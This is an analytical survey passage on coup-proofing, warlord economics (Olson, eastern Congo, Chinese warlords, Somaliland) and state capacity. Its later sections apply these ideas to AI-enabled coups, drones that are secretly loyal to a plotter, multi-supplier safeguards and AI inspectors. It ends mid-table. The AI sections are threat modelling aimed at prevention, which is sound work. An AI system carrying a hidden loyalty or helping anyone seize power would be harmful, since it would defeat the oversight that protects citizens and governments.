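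De Bruin counts Sierra Leone as a success because Stevens created a counterweight and no coup removed him. Powell thinks the same policies left the country vulnerable to rebellion, and it fell into civil war in 1991, after Stevens had retired. Counterbalancing can therefore protect the ruler who adopts it while leaving a successor more vulnerable to rebellion.

Mali's results were more mixed. By 2012 it had an army of 7,300 and paramilitary forces of 4,800, led by a presidential guard called the Red Berets. Forecasters considered it one of the countries most at risk of a coup, yet it had gone two decades without one. It kept struggling with rebellion, however. Then soldiers angry about how the president was fighting the rebels overthrew him, and the Red Berets tried and failed to reverse the coup. If counterbalancing had weakened the army, it may eventually have helped cause the kind of coup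 it was supposed to prevent.

Evidence from wars between states supports the claim that these policies weaken armies. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) describes a study of battles from 1965 to 1999, which found that attackers that had done more than their opponents to prevent coups lost more soldiers for each defender they killed. But Sudduth points out that Powell didn't directly test whether counterbalancing made armies worse at fighting rebels. Powell showed that having more armed organisations was associated with more civil conflict, and he attributed this to weaker armies.

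The damage to an army's performance can be reversed. Late in the Iran-Iraq War, Saddam Hussein decided that defeat threatened him more than his officers did. He began promoting soldiers on merit and letting commanders train together and talk to one another, and the army's performance improved quickly. This suggests that the harm comes more from hostile treatment of the army than from the number of forces.

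### Excluding rivals from power

Some rulers protect themselves by removing potential plotters from the government. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) found that in sub-Saharan Africa, where rulers often exclude whole ethnic groups, exclusion makes a coup less likely and a civil war more likely. The most dangerous people to exclude were those who had helped the ruler take power. In the first three years after a purge, these former allies and members of their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the government.

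The allies begin by sharing control of the state's armed forces, but only nominally, because each faction has its own loyal officers and could use them without the others' consent. No faction can be sure that the others won't strike first, so each prepares for that possibility, which makes the others more afraid. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of Roessler's later book, including more groups also creates tension, because it leaves less for each existing partner and so gives them a reason to plot.

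Excluded allies make capable rebels because they know how the government works and have experience organising people. The ruler also loses their help. Bleck (2020), in *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, describes how Sudan's Omar al-Bashir and his allies split with a rival's network because they feared it would take over the government. After the split, the regime no longer had the local intermediaries who had helped it contain an earlier rebellion in Darfur, in the west of the country.

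The sixteenfold figure probably overstates how much danger the purges create. Rulers may purge allies who are already preparing to fight, and some of them would have rebelled anyway. Other purges may reduce the risk of war. Sudduth cites her work with Braithwaite, which found that in autocracies that had already had a civil war, purging military officers made another one less likely. They argue that a ruler who can remove powerful officers looks strong. So Roessler's result doesn't apply to every purge, and it is most convincing where the excluded people can take an organised following with them.

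Roessler also found that rulers are more likely to share power when both they and their rivals could mobilise a strong force. When they do, rebellion is less likely but a coup is more likely. Sharing power, like counterbalancing, seems to reduce one danger while increasing another.

### How strong the evidence is

Rulers who expect coups create more armed forces, so it is hard to tell what effect those forces have. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found that autocrats add counterweights after surviving a failed coup. The effect was moderate, based on a comparison of changes over time in countries with and without a failed coup. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État*, tested 66 possible factors in more than three million statistical models and found that past coups are among the best predictors of new ones. A failed coup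 could therefore lead to both a new force and another attempt, even if the force didn't provoke that attempt. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule out this kind of explanation.

It is less clear how this problem affects her finding that counterbalanced coups fail more often. The comparison understates how useful counterweights are if rulers create them when they face especially capable plotters, and overstates it if rulers create them after defeating a coup, when their opponents are weak. Kyzym's result points towards the second possibility. Still, De Bruin's case studies show some forces resisting coups, which is hard to explain if counterweights are only a sign of a secure ruler.

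Researchers also disagree about whether counterbalancing prevents coup attempts. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) found different results with each of its two measures. Böhmelt and Pilster's *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (2015) found a pattern that differed from both.

| Study | Measure of counterbalancing | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
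|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Forces outside the army's command | No fewer, and more after a new force | Less likely |
| Powell, 2012 | Paramilitary troops relative to the army | Fewer | Less likely |
| Powell, 2012 | Number of effective organisations | No effect | No effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Balance between rival organisations | Fewest at a middle level | Reviewers disagree |

Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, reports that Böhmelt and Pilster found the risk of a coup was lowest when a state had two equally strong armed organisations. Jin says they found the same pattern for the success of coups, but Sudduth says they found no relationship with success.

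De Bruin's measure seems the best of these for testing whether a rival force can stop a coup, because she checked who commanded each force. Earlier researchers mostly relied on an annual handbook of the world's armed forces, whose contributors didn't always define paramilitary forces the same way. But her measure is also the newest, and the economist Jerg Gutmann has said he would like to see exactly how her results for coup success change with other indicators.

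These differences also weaken Powell's claim that rulers trade coups for civil war. In his 2014 study, he found more civil conflict in states with more effective organisations, but in his 2012 study, the number of effective organisations had no effect on coups. By that measure, rulers got more civil conflict without getting fewer coups. Roessler provides better support for the trade because he found that the same policy both reduced coups and increased civil war.

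*States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence* (2013) introduced a separate dataset on militias that support governments. Its model of armed conflict also linked these militias to a higher risk of civil war. But a government that expects a rebellion might recruit militias to fight it, so here too the causation could run in the other direction.

A ruler may gain less safety over a whole career than the yearly figures suggest. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* (2015) covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became less frequent there, but rulers stayed in office longer and still faced a high risk of eventually being overthrown in one.

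A government's reason for dividing its forces may matter as much as the division itself. In *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, Dworschak (2020) distinguishes forces that a government sets against each other from forces that it trains for different tasks. India, for example, has little reason to fear a coup, but it has large conventional forces to deter Pakistan and mobile units to fight insurgents. Dworschak found that soldiers were less likely to join an uprising when their government had divided its forces by task, whereas earlier studies had found more defections where governments divided forces to prevent coups. Powell's doctoral research is consistent with this. It found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when extensive coup-proofing coincided with a high risk of a coup.

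### Buying AI from several suppliers

In an AI-enabled coup, a few people use AI to do what once required many soldiers. One proposal for preventing this is for governments to buy the AI in critical systems from several independent suppliers. An army might use one company's models in some of its drones and a competitor's in the rest. None of the research on coups covers this arrangement, so we can only infer what that research implies for AI.

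Using several AI suppliers would make a coup harder to coordinate, because a plotter would have to compromise more than one system. But De Bruin found that coordination was the less important obstacle in human coups, and AI may weaken that obstacle further. A plotter who wants the presidential guard's help has to approach a commander who might report the plot, whereas someone who has stolen the passwords to two companies' systems doesn't have to persuade anyone.

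The more important obstacle, resistance by people who would lose from the coup, doesn't automatically carry over to AI forces. A presidential guard fights partly because its members expect to lose their jobs, or worse, if the plotters win. A drone has no such stake, and would refuse to take part only if its developers had trained it to refuse illegal orders and nobody had undone the training. The companies that develop the AI would have reason to resist, since a rival's chief executive who seized power could cancel their contracts or take over their businesses. But they would need to see what was happening and be able to intervene, and an army that runs a company's model on its own secure computers may allow neither.

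How a government combines its suppliers' systems could matter more than how many suppliers it has. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 20% chance of selling drones that are secretly loyal to a plotter. If any one fleet could carry out a coup alone, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 49%, compared with 20% for a single supplier. If one loyal fleet could stop the other two, a coup would need all three to be disloyal, and the chance of that is 0.8%. These figures assume that the suppliers don't share an underlying model.

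Even a good balance between suppliers would offer little protection against the head of government. Rulers use counterbalancing to protect themselves from soldiers. De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups but not self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally seizes more power. If every supplier's drones obey the president, the president doesn't need to coordinate with anyone and no rival force can resist. This lack of protection is serious because a head of government may be the person most likely to attempt an AI-enabled seizure of power. To provide it, some of the systems would have to require approval from a body the president can't dismiss, such as a court or a legislative committee.

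AI systems wouldn't resent a new competitor as soldiers do, but the soldiers they replaced might. An army that saw the government building an automated force outside its command would have good reason to think it was about to lose its influence. De Bruin's finding about new forces suggests the first year or so could be the most dangerous. A government could reduce the danger by introducing the new systems within the army's existing units, although the army would then control them.

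Using several suppliers could also lead to the poor coordination that Powell describes. Drones that can't share information might fire on one another, as Zaire's air force bombed its own soldiers. Governments could avoid some of this by dividing the work by task, as India does. One company's AI could handle supplies and another's could handle air defence. But the company handling supplies couldn't easily tell whether the air-defence system had a hidden loyalty.

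It might be better to have an unarmed AI from one supplier inspect another supplier's AI. An army can't easily do this with human forces, because a guard too weak to fight can't do much about a coup it discovers. An AI inspector could be useful if it found the problem before the army deployed the drones, when officials could still cancel the order. Being unarmed, it also couldn't turn a failed coup into a civil war. But it would need full access to the other company's model and training data, which that company would probably resist giving to a competitor.

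## Why some armed groups govern and others plunder

Rulers who divide their armies still have a state to protect. Where a state has lost control of its territory, each armed group may rule its own villages, and nobody can overrule it. Some of these groups run courts and chase thieves, while others take the cattle and leave. If many holders end up with powerful AI and no government can restrain them, the risk will depend a lot on which kind of group they resemble.

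### Why a bandit might settle down

The economist Mancur Olson found his explanation for why some armed groups govern instead of plundering while reading about Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) argues that this preference made sense. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who holds a territory alone, whom Olson calls a stationary bandit, can take from it every year, so he does better by taking only part of what people produce and keeping other thieves out.

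Such a ruler has what Olson calls an "encompassing interest" in his territory, because he receives a share of any growth. If his share is a third, he will spend money on roads or public order as long as each extra dollar adds at least three dollars to the territory's income. He won't pay for a road that costs a dollar and adds two, although his subjects would gain from it. He will also set taxes at the rate that brings in the most money. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a self-interested majority would choose a lower rate, because its members also earn their living in the economy that high taxes damage.

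Whether a ruler taxes or plunders depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose a herd is worth $100 and yields $10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to stay twenty more years can collect $200 by taxing the herd. A ruler who expects to stay only one more year would collect $10 in tax, and so gains more by seizing the herd for $100. Promising not to seize it doesn't solve this, since no court can hold an autocrat to a promise. Olson concludes that an autocrat with no reason to care about the future becomes a roving bandit.

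Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits but hardly profit-maximisers. Olson accepts that autocrats also want military power and prestige, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because his theory predicts how a greedy ruler will behave, and a ruler committed to a cause may starve the people who pay his taxes.

### Taxing coltan and taxing gold

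Eastern Congo has had many armed groups since the 1990s, and some have run small states. One group had 2,377 fighters and staff in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It held censuses, punished theft and set its business tax to compete with the government's.

In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) used two jumps in mineral prices to study where armed groups settle. His team reconstructed the history since 1995 of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites. Surveyors spent a week in each village and interviewed six to eight households in private. Meanwhile, villagers they had trained compiled a separate history, and the surveyors compared the two.

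The first price increase came in 2000, when Sony announced the PlayStation 2 and mineral processors rushed to buy coltan, which is used in electronics. The price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The second was a long rise in the price of gold, mostly after 2006, as investors looked for somewhere safe to put their money. Congolese armed groups had little influence on either price.

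Gold is easier for miners to hide than coltan. A coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, which porters carry out in sacks. A gold miner finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams, and may swallow it to get it to market. The table, calculated from the estimates in the article's 2018 manuscript, shows what happened when the world price of each mineral doubled.

| Change in the chance, in a given year, that... | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
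|---|---|---|
| someone attacks the village or its mines | +14 points | no clear effect |
| an armed group controls the mine | +5 points | no clear effect |
| an armed group taxes output leaving the mine | +4 points | no clear effect |
| an armed group charges miners to enter | no clear effect | +3 points (weak evidence) |
| an armed group controls the village | no clear effect | +8 points |
| an armed group provides security in the village | no clear effect | +10 points |

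When coltan became valuable, armed groups put roadblocks at the mine exits, taxed the sacks and guarded the miners. They did this mainly near airstrips, where traders could fly the coltan out. When gold became valuable, they moved into the villages where miners' families spent the earnings. The average mine in the sample is a ten-hour walk from its village.

Gold also gave the groups a reason to build an administration. They could tax the income from gold only by keeping track of people, so they taxed food markets and set up tax offices. When the price of coltan rose, by contrast, armed groups became more likely to close their tax offices and courts in the nearby villages, presumably because roadblocks brought in more money.

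Different groups were active in the two periods, which may explain some of the difference. Militias and rebels from outside the area dominated during the coltan boom, but by the time the price of gold rose, soldiers of the Congolese army were running many of the protection rackets. Still, the results for taxes and administration became stronger when Sánchez de la Sierra compared each group only with itself over time.

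### Did the villagers gain?

He measured welfare by combining households' livestock purchases, the number of weddings (which are expensive) and the number of people moving into the village. Villages scored 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia controlled them than when nobody did, and 0.32 higher under Congolese army soldiers. Armed groups from outside the area made no clear difference.

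Because armed groups might choose villages that are about to prosper, Sánchez de la Sierra used a 2003 peace agreement that led many groups to leave their villages for reasons of national politics. He found that a militia's presence raised the index by 0.71 standard deviations. This large effect came mostly from people moving in, while households' savings hardly changed. People may move to a guarded village because everywhere else is worse. So the evidence that protection attracted people is stronger than the evidence that it made them richer.

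Well-organised groups didn't necessarily make villagers better off. Groups from outside ran a tax administration in 68% of the years they controlled a village and a court in 70%, about as often as the regional militias, but villagers didn't measurably benefit. Popularity wasn't enough either. Where researchers asked, households considered village militias legitimate in 75% of cases and regional militias in only 20%, but the welfare gains came from the regional militias, probably because the village militias were too weak to protect anyone.

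### What fighters did after losing their villages

A companion study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024; first circulated as *On the Ends of the State*), tested Olson's claim about time more directly. It followed a rebel group, the FDLR, before and after the group lost its territory.

From 2005, FDLR factions settled in Basile, a remote district surrounded by forest, and came to control most of it. They collected about $65 a year from each household through poll taxes, tolls and market taxes, and they ran courts. Armed groups attacked these villages about half as often as others. In March 2009, the Congolese army and the United Nations sent about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 fighters. The FDLR retreated into the forest, mostly without a fight. Government soldiers began collecting informal taxes, but they often lived far from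 the villages and left them unguarded.

The fighters then came back to rob the people they used to tax. Before the operation, the FDLR had attacked 7% of these villages in an average year. The operation raised that figure by 24 percentage points relative to other villages. Most of the increase came from looting, and none came from attempts to retake villages. The raiders avoided villages with soldiers in them. They were more likely to rob rich households but no more likely to attack officials or militia members, which suggests the motive was theft rather than revenge. Attacks by other armed groups didn't rise. The raids lasted four or five years, until the army had established itself and the fighters moved away.

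Henn and colleagues also calculated how long a group had to expect to stay before taxing a village brought in more than raiding it. An average raid brought in goods worth $5,465 and taxing brought in about $1,490 a month, so taxing was better for a group that expected to keep the village for more than about 3.7 months. Equivalently, if a group collects at the end of each month, taxing brings in more as long as the group's chance of losing the village is below about 21% a month. Both thresholds assume that a village pays nothing after a raid. If it still paid something, the group would need to be more secure before taxing became the better choice. The Becker Friedman Institute's *On the Ends of the State* quotes an armed man who had reached much the same conclusion: "The bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it."

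After the operation, the average household lost $24 less a year to taxes and theft combined. But the share of villages that suffered kidnapping in a given year rose by 23 percentage points, the share that suffered plunder rose by 20, and the share that suffered rape rose by 12.

This is strong evidence that time matters, because the same fighters faced the same villages before and after. But it comes from one operation in one district, where the original sample included only 18 villages. A second survey in 2022 added more villages and found the same pattern.

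The government had tried negotiating earlier, and under the 2003 agreement it gave several armed groups places in the national army. Violence in the villages they had controlled fell from 30% to less than 10%, and looting didn't rise. But new armed groups multiplied in the following years, and some demanded government jobs. Henn and colleagues think people learned from the agreement that they could gain by rebelling. That is plausible, but the evidence is a region-wide trend that could have had other causes.

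### Warlords in China

China's warlord period began when President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, leaving regional commanders whose soldiers were loyal to them personally. It officially ended when the Nationalists reunified the country in 1928. Most warlords wanted to hold a particular territory, so by Olson's reasoning many should have governed it fairly well.

The Chinese warlord Yan Xishan controlled Shanxi province for most of the years from 1911 to 1949 and promoted industry there. In Sichuan, where several commanders fought over the same districts, some collected land taxes years or even decades in advance. Taxing that far ahead is close to confiscation, and it suits a commander who doubts he will still hold the district next year.

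Systematic evidence also suggests that warlords did some good. Diao (2019), in *Do “Stationary Bandits” Promote Economic Growth?*, found that firms grew faster in counties with a warlord's garrison. Diao used Yuan's sudden death as a natural experiment to reduce the bias from warlords choosing prosperous places. But firms could do well while the peasants who paid for the armies did badly. Xu and Yang, in *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition*, studied the aftermath of an earlier Chinese civil war that ended in 1864. They linked better long-run development partly to leaders who expected to govern for longer.

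Feng fits the theory less well than Olson suggests. He moved between several provinces in the 1920s and betrayed an ally to seize Beijing in 1924, so he can't have expected to hold any one place for long. He was also a devout Methodist who banned alcohol and lived simply, and his beliefs may explain his conduct better than his time horizon does.

Even a warlord who cared about his own territory had little reason to care about anyone else's. Yan built Shanxi's railways to a different width from the rest of China's, which made the province harder to invade but its coal and iron harder to export. The main railway lines crossed many territories, and retreating armies tore up the track. By 1925, fighting had destroyed at least half the locomotives on the line between Nanjing and Shanghai, and one warlord's soldiers were sleeping in 300 freight cars parked on it. According to the Association for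 Asian Studies' *A Tale of Two Warlords*, one contemporary thought the warlords had harmed China more in sixteen years than foreign gunboats could have in a hundred.

Foreign support made some warlords less dependent on the people around them. Zhang Zuolin, who ruled Manchuria, nearly lost power in 1925 when a leading general rebelled against him. He survived partly because his soldiers saw signs that Japan still supported him. But foreign support wasn't a reliable substitute for popular support, since Japanese officers killed Zhang three years later.

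The warlords had no lasting forum for settling disputes. They formed alliances against whoever became too strong, then turned on one another. Beijing still had a national government, but the warlords fought over it more than they used it to settle disputes, because foreign powers passed on surplus customs revenue to whichever government they recognised there. The early wars were less violent than the later ones. Commanders limited the fighting to preserve their armies, and one sent his defeated enemies home by train, hoping for the same treatment if he lost.

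### Somalia and Somaliland

Somalia's central government collapsed in January 1991. In the capital, Mogadishu, two leaders of the movement that had overthrown the government soon fought each other and ended up dividing the city. In the north-west, clan leaders declared an independent Somaliland in May 1991. The politics of the two regions diverged even though both were poor and full of weapons.

Militias in the south could support themselves without anyone producing much. They fought over ports and farmland, looted food aid during the famine of 1992, and charged relief agencies for protection. Foreign governments supported competing factions and sponsored a long series of peace conferences, where a faction leader with enough armed men to be worth inviting could gain recognition and perhaps a ministry. Henn and colleagues suspect the same incentive in Congo.

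Somaliland's early leaders fought too. Clan militias clashed in 1992 over Berbera, the main port, and a larger war broke out in 1994. But clan elders repeatedly brought the sides together. In 1993 they met for about four months in the town of Borama, at a conference that local people largely paid for. There they agreed on a charter, chose a president and gave elders a permanent upper house of parliament. Another conference helped end the second war in 1997.

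The political scientist Nicholas Eubank has argued that a lack of foreign money helped Somaliland. No country recognised it, so its government couldn't get ordinary aid and had to bargain with its own people for taxes. The most important source of revenue was the port of Berbera. Herders can hide livestock in the countryside, but animals bound for Saudi Arabia have to pass through a port, which makes them taxable, as coltan is. The clan that controlled the port could demand a say in government before giving up the revenue.

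Two cases can't show which difference mattered most. One family of clans formed a majority in Somaliland, and British colonial rule had left elders there with more authority than elders in the south. The south also had the capital and the best farmland, so its factions had more to fight over. Eubank's explanation fits the bargaining over Berbera well, but cutting off aid to another divided country might only make its militias plunder more.

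The comparison also complicates Olson's account of how power-sharing begins. He thought evenly matched groups would share power if they were too intermingled to split into small autocracies. Mogadishu's factions lived in one city and still split it. Somaliland's clans mostly had their own areas yet shared power, and they had a port everyone needed and elders each side would listen to.

### Would holders of AI tax or loot?

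None of these cases involves AI, so applying them to AI is inference. The comparison is most useful if governments can no longer enforce their laws against AI developers, or if governments themselves hold the powerful AI.

A developer with a unique model can sell access to it, which is like taxing a village, or use it once for a large theft or a grab for power. The better choice depends partly on how long the developer expects to stay ahead. If access earns $2 billion a month and the theft would bring in $10 billion, selling earns more if the lead lasts longer than five months. By several measures, closed models lead open-weight ones by less than that, so a developer that considered only its current lead would be tempted to steal. But a successful developer expects to keep releasing new models, so its horizon is much longer than any one lead. The danger would come when it expected to lose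 its place for good, for example because a rival was about to pull far ahead or a government was about to close it down.

However, secure tenure has a serious drawback. Olson compares a settled autocrat with chaos, and most of his autocrats eventually die or lose power. A ruler whose AI made him impossible to remove would have the longest time horizon of all, but that kind of rule is one of the catastrophes people hope to prevent.

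Large data centres are like coltan, because a government can find them and so tax them, inspect them and set conditions on their use. Model weights are more like gold, because they are easy to copy and hide. The Congolese groups couldn't find the gold, so they went where people spent it. A government that can't find a copied model could likewise watch the companies people use to run it or act on its output, such as those that rent out chips or make DNA to order.

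The comparison between gold and small AI models is limited because a miner must spend gold to benefit from it, while a terrorist can use a small model at home without ever buying anything suspicious. Visibility also creates risk. Attacks increased where coltan became valuable, and the features that make a data centre easy to govern also make it easy to target.

The military operation in Basile took away the FDLR's income but left much of its capability. A government could make the same mistake with a rogue developer if it seized the developer's data centre but not every copy of the weights. The developer would still need chips to run the model, whereas the FDLR's fighters could keep using their rifles in the forest. The largest models need the most chips, so the mistake would be less dangerous with them than with small ones.

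A president whose police and army ran on AI models rented from another country would need less support at home, just as Zhang did while Japan backed him. But a supplier that can switch off a model has more control over its client than Japan had over Zhang, and could use that control to demand restraint. Whether it did would depend on what it wanted from the client.

Somaliland's experience suggests that AI rivals should set up a place to settle disputes before they need it, and that it works better when they all depend on something shared, as Somaliland's clans did on the port of Berbera. For AI rivals, that might be chips from the same few factories. But the elders at Borama had known one another's families for generations, and their clans were exhausted by war. Rival governments that still hope to win the AI race may have no comparable reason to compromise.

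The most worrying difference is that a ruler with powerful AI may need other people less. Olson's bandit protects his subjects because their work pays for his army. Suppose a ruler takes a third of his subjects' income. If a $1 million school would raise that income by $6 million, he collects an extra $2 million, so he builds it. If AI does most of the work and the school would add only $1.5 million, he would collect $500,000, which is less than the school costs, so he doesn't build it. If AI also does the fighting, he doesn't need to fear that his subjects will desert or rebel. He might then behave like the armed groups that closed their village courts when coltan became valuable, though those groups still needed miners.

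The best counterexample is the oil-rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf, which depend very little on taxing their citizens' incomes yet give them good schools and hospitals. A ruler made enormously rich by AI could do the same with a tiny share of his wealth. But the Gulf monarchies still need some citizens as soldiers and officials, and they have reason to fear unrest. A ruler who didn't need his subjects' service or fear unrest could still be generous, but they would have no way to force him to be.

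## What happens when capabilities spread faster than governments can respond

The armed groups in eastern Congo and Somalia moved into areas where governments had already lost control. AI could make such areas more common if it gave private groups new ways to do harm before police, courts and regulators learned how to respond. Some governments would respond much better than others, and political scientists have spent decades measuring that difference and its consequences.

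### Measuring what a government can do

A government's results are a poor measure of its abilities. If many children die young, the state may be unable to run clinics, or its rulers may prefer to spend the money elsewhere. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) instead used 21 indicators covering 1960 to 2015 to look for signs of three abilities: raising revenue, using force and administering. One indicator is the share of tax revenue that comes from income tax, which requires far more record-keeping than a port tariff. Others include how often a country holds a census and how much of its territory the central government controls.

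They treat state capacity as something nobody can observe directly but which influences every indicator. In their statistical model, the value of indicator k for a given country and year is

x_k = c_k + λ_k × y + ε_k,

where y is the country's capacity that year, λ_k is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, c_k is a constant and ε_k is random error. An algorithm then estimates which values of y best explain all the indicators together. Countries can have gaps in their records, since any one indicator is only a clue.

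Hanson and Sigman also tried to score the three abilities separately, but the algorithm reached a stable answer only when they estimated a single score. They think this is because the abilities support one another. For example, a state needs force to collect taxes and tax revenue to pay its soldiers.

The scores range from −2.31 to 2.96, and they predict some outcomes that were not used in any of the indicators. Economists once mailed ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the post offices to return them. Among equally rich countries, those scoring one point higher returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters and returned them 69 days sooner.

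Police officers per person had almost no correlation with capacity (0.03), while ratings of the bureaucracy's quality correlated very strongly with it (0.81). Weak governments often hire more guards because they are weak. If AI follows the same pattern, a government's spending on AI surveillance will be a poor measure of how well it can handle an emergency.

### What weakness predicts

*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) covers 161 countries from 1945 to 1999, a period with 127 civil wars that each killed at least 1,000 people. Fearon and Laitin found that $1,000 less income per head, in 1985 dollars, was associated with 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. Once they accounted for income, neither ethnic and religious diversity nor democracy made a clear difference. The table shows the estimated chance of a civil war over ten years for otherwise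 typical countries.

| Feature | Lower-risk country | Higher-risk country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 1% (at $9,505) | 18% (at $573) |
| Population | 6.4% (1.4 million) | 16.4% (56.3 million) |
| Mountains | 6.5% (none) | 13.2% (about half the country) |
| Oil | 10% (not a major exporter) | 21% (major exporter) |

Fearon and Laitin think income matters mainly because it reflects how far the police and the administration reach. Many rebel forces have only a few hundred or a few thousand fighters, and a government that knew who and where they were could defeat them fairly easily. Rebels survive by hiding, which is easier in mountains, in a large population, or where villagers fear the rebels more than they trust the police. Poverty could also cause war by making fighters easier to recruit, since a young man without a job gives up less by joining a rebellion. Fearon and Laitin tried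 to separate the two explanations but admit their evidence isn't definitive.

The median country's income roughly doubled between 1950 and 1999, which by their model should have cut its odds of civil war by about 35%. Yet wars kept breaking out at much the same rate, as if something else had been raising the odds by about 2% a year. They conjecture that small arms became easier to get, that knowledge of guerrilla methods spread, or that some countries stayed poor while others grew. If the spread of guerrilla methods is the explanation, rebels' methods improved about as fast as governments did for half a century.

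*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone and colleagues, 2010) describes work by the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of researchers, to forecast civil wars, collapses of democratic government and mass killings by states. The model covers crises from 1955 to 2003 and uses four facts about a country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and official discrimination against minorities. It could distinguish, with over 80% accuracy, countries two years away from a crisis from countries that stayed stable.

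That is impressive, but crises are rare, so most warnings would still be false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are two years from a crisis, and the model classifies 80% of each group correctly. It would flag 16 of the 20 crises and 196 of the 980 stable cases, so a flagged country would have only about a 7.5% chance of a crisis.

Regime type was the best predictor, and partial democracies divided into hostile factions were in the most danger. Fearon and Laitin also found 68% higher odds of war in regimes that mixed democracy and autocracy than in full autocracies. Some of this may be circular. The political scientist James Vreeland pointed out in 2008 that the standard index of regimes places countries in the middle of its scale partly because of political violence.

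### The narrow corridor

A state strong enough to protect people is also strong enough to oppress them. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty therefore needs a society organised well enough to restrain the state, and that the two have to grow stronger together. The corridor is the space between two outcomes. If the state gets too far ahead, it becomes what they call a despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign. If society gets too far ahead, the Leviathan is absent, and nobody can enforce the law.

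On this account, the same shock can have opposite effects in different countries. War pushed many European rulers to build armies and tax offices. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast Prussia, where this pressure produced a despotic state, with Switzerland, where citizens kept control of the state they built, and Montenegro, where the clans resisted having much of a state.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea to AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They think it could push a free country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it for surveillance and control on a scale human officials could never manage. If the same abilities spread quickly to private groups instead, the state might become unable to govern them and lose its legitimacy.

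Giving AI to a weak government doesn't necessarily make it stronger. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the department responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the model's findings. Private groups have bottlenecks too, but a small gang has far less to coordinate.

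### Did printing cause civil wars?

Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had already predicted in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, that the spread of powerful AI would be at least as destabilising as the printing press. He says the press led to civil wars and uprisings before it drove the consolidation of the modern nation state. His main example is the English Civil War. By the 1640s the output of England's presses was growing rapidly and censorship had broken down, so religious dissenters could find like-minded people and organise against the Church.

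Hammond thinks AI will weaken liberal governments in particular. In the second essay of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he argues that businesses will adopt AI faster than ministries, and that constitutional rights will stop the state from using it in ways that private organisations can. He expects people will then increasingly buy security and other public services from companies. In the series, he forecasts that by the 2040s countries will have divided into police states or monarchies, failed states, and open societies that have rebuilt their governments around AI.

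The timing is a problem for his comparison. William Caxton set up England's first press in 1476, 166 years before the war. By 1642 the king and Parliament had plenty of other things to fight about, including taxes, religion and rebellions in Scotland and Ireland. Some of the causation also ran the other way. Censorship collapsed in 1641 because Parliament, already in conflict with the king, abolished the court that enforced it. (Hammond dates the collapse to 1643, when Parliament was in fact trying to bring licensing back.)

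Hammond also cites a study that points away from his conclusion, because the technologies it examines made the state stronger. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that as railways and telegraph lines spread across the United States between 1817 and 1905, politicians could monitor distant officials more easily, and the federal bureaucracy grew.

The best reply to the printing argument comes from *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, a New Atlantis essay about cheap AI-guided drones that doesn't mention Hammond. The Catholic Church lost much of Europe in the first century of print, but it reformed in response and became more centralised, more professional and better able to expand overseas. The essay predicts that capable states will adapt to AI in a similar way, while fragile ones will lose territory to warlords or to companies with powerful backers. This is hardly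 reassuring, because the essay also predicts that the surviving states will monitor their citizens' communications and reading habits.

Both forecasts expect countries to diverge, but they disagree mainly about which countries can adapt. The New Atlantis places North America among the regions with the necessary technology and institutions, whereas Hammond predicts that the United States would be a failed state by the 2040s if not for scattered well-run local jurisdictions. Hanson and Sigman's scores can't settle this, because they end in 2015 and measure how well a state performs its existing functions, not how quickly it can change.

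### Small wars and large dangers

If fragile states lose control first, the damage may not stay inside their borders. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other wars not fought between great powers could, as AI advances, contribute to catastrophic risk on anything like the scale of a great-power war. They hypothesize that these smaller wars make great-power war more likely, and that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from losing control of AI.

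For terrorism, they use a simple product:

expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity.

Because the factors multiply, a war that raised each of them by 20% would raise the expected harm by 73%. Kempkey and colleagues judge how likely each factor is to increase as AI advances, but they don't estimate by how much. They use the vocabulary of British intelligence analysts, in which "unlikely" means 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

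| Route | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
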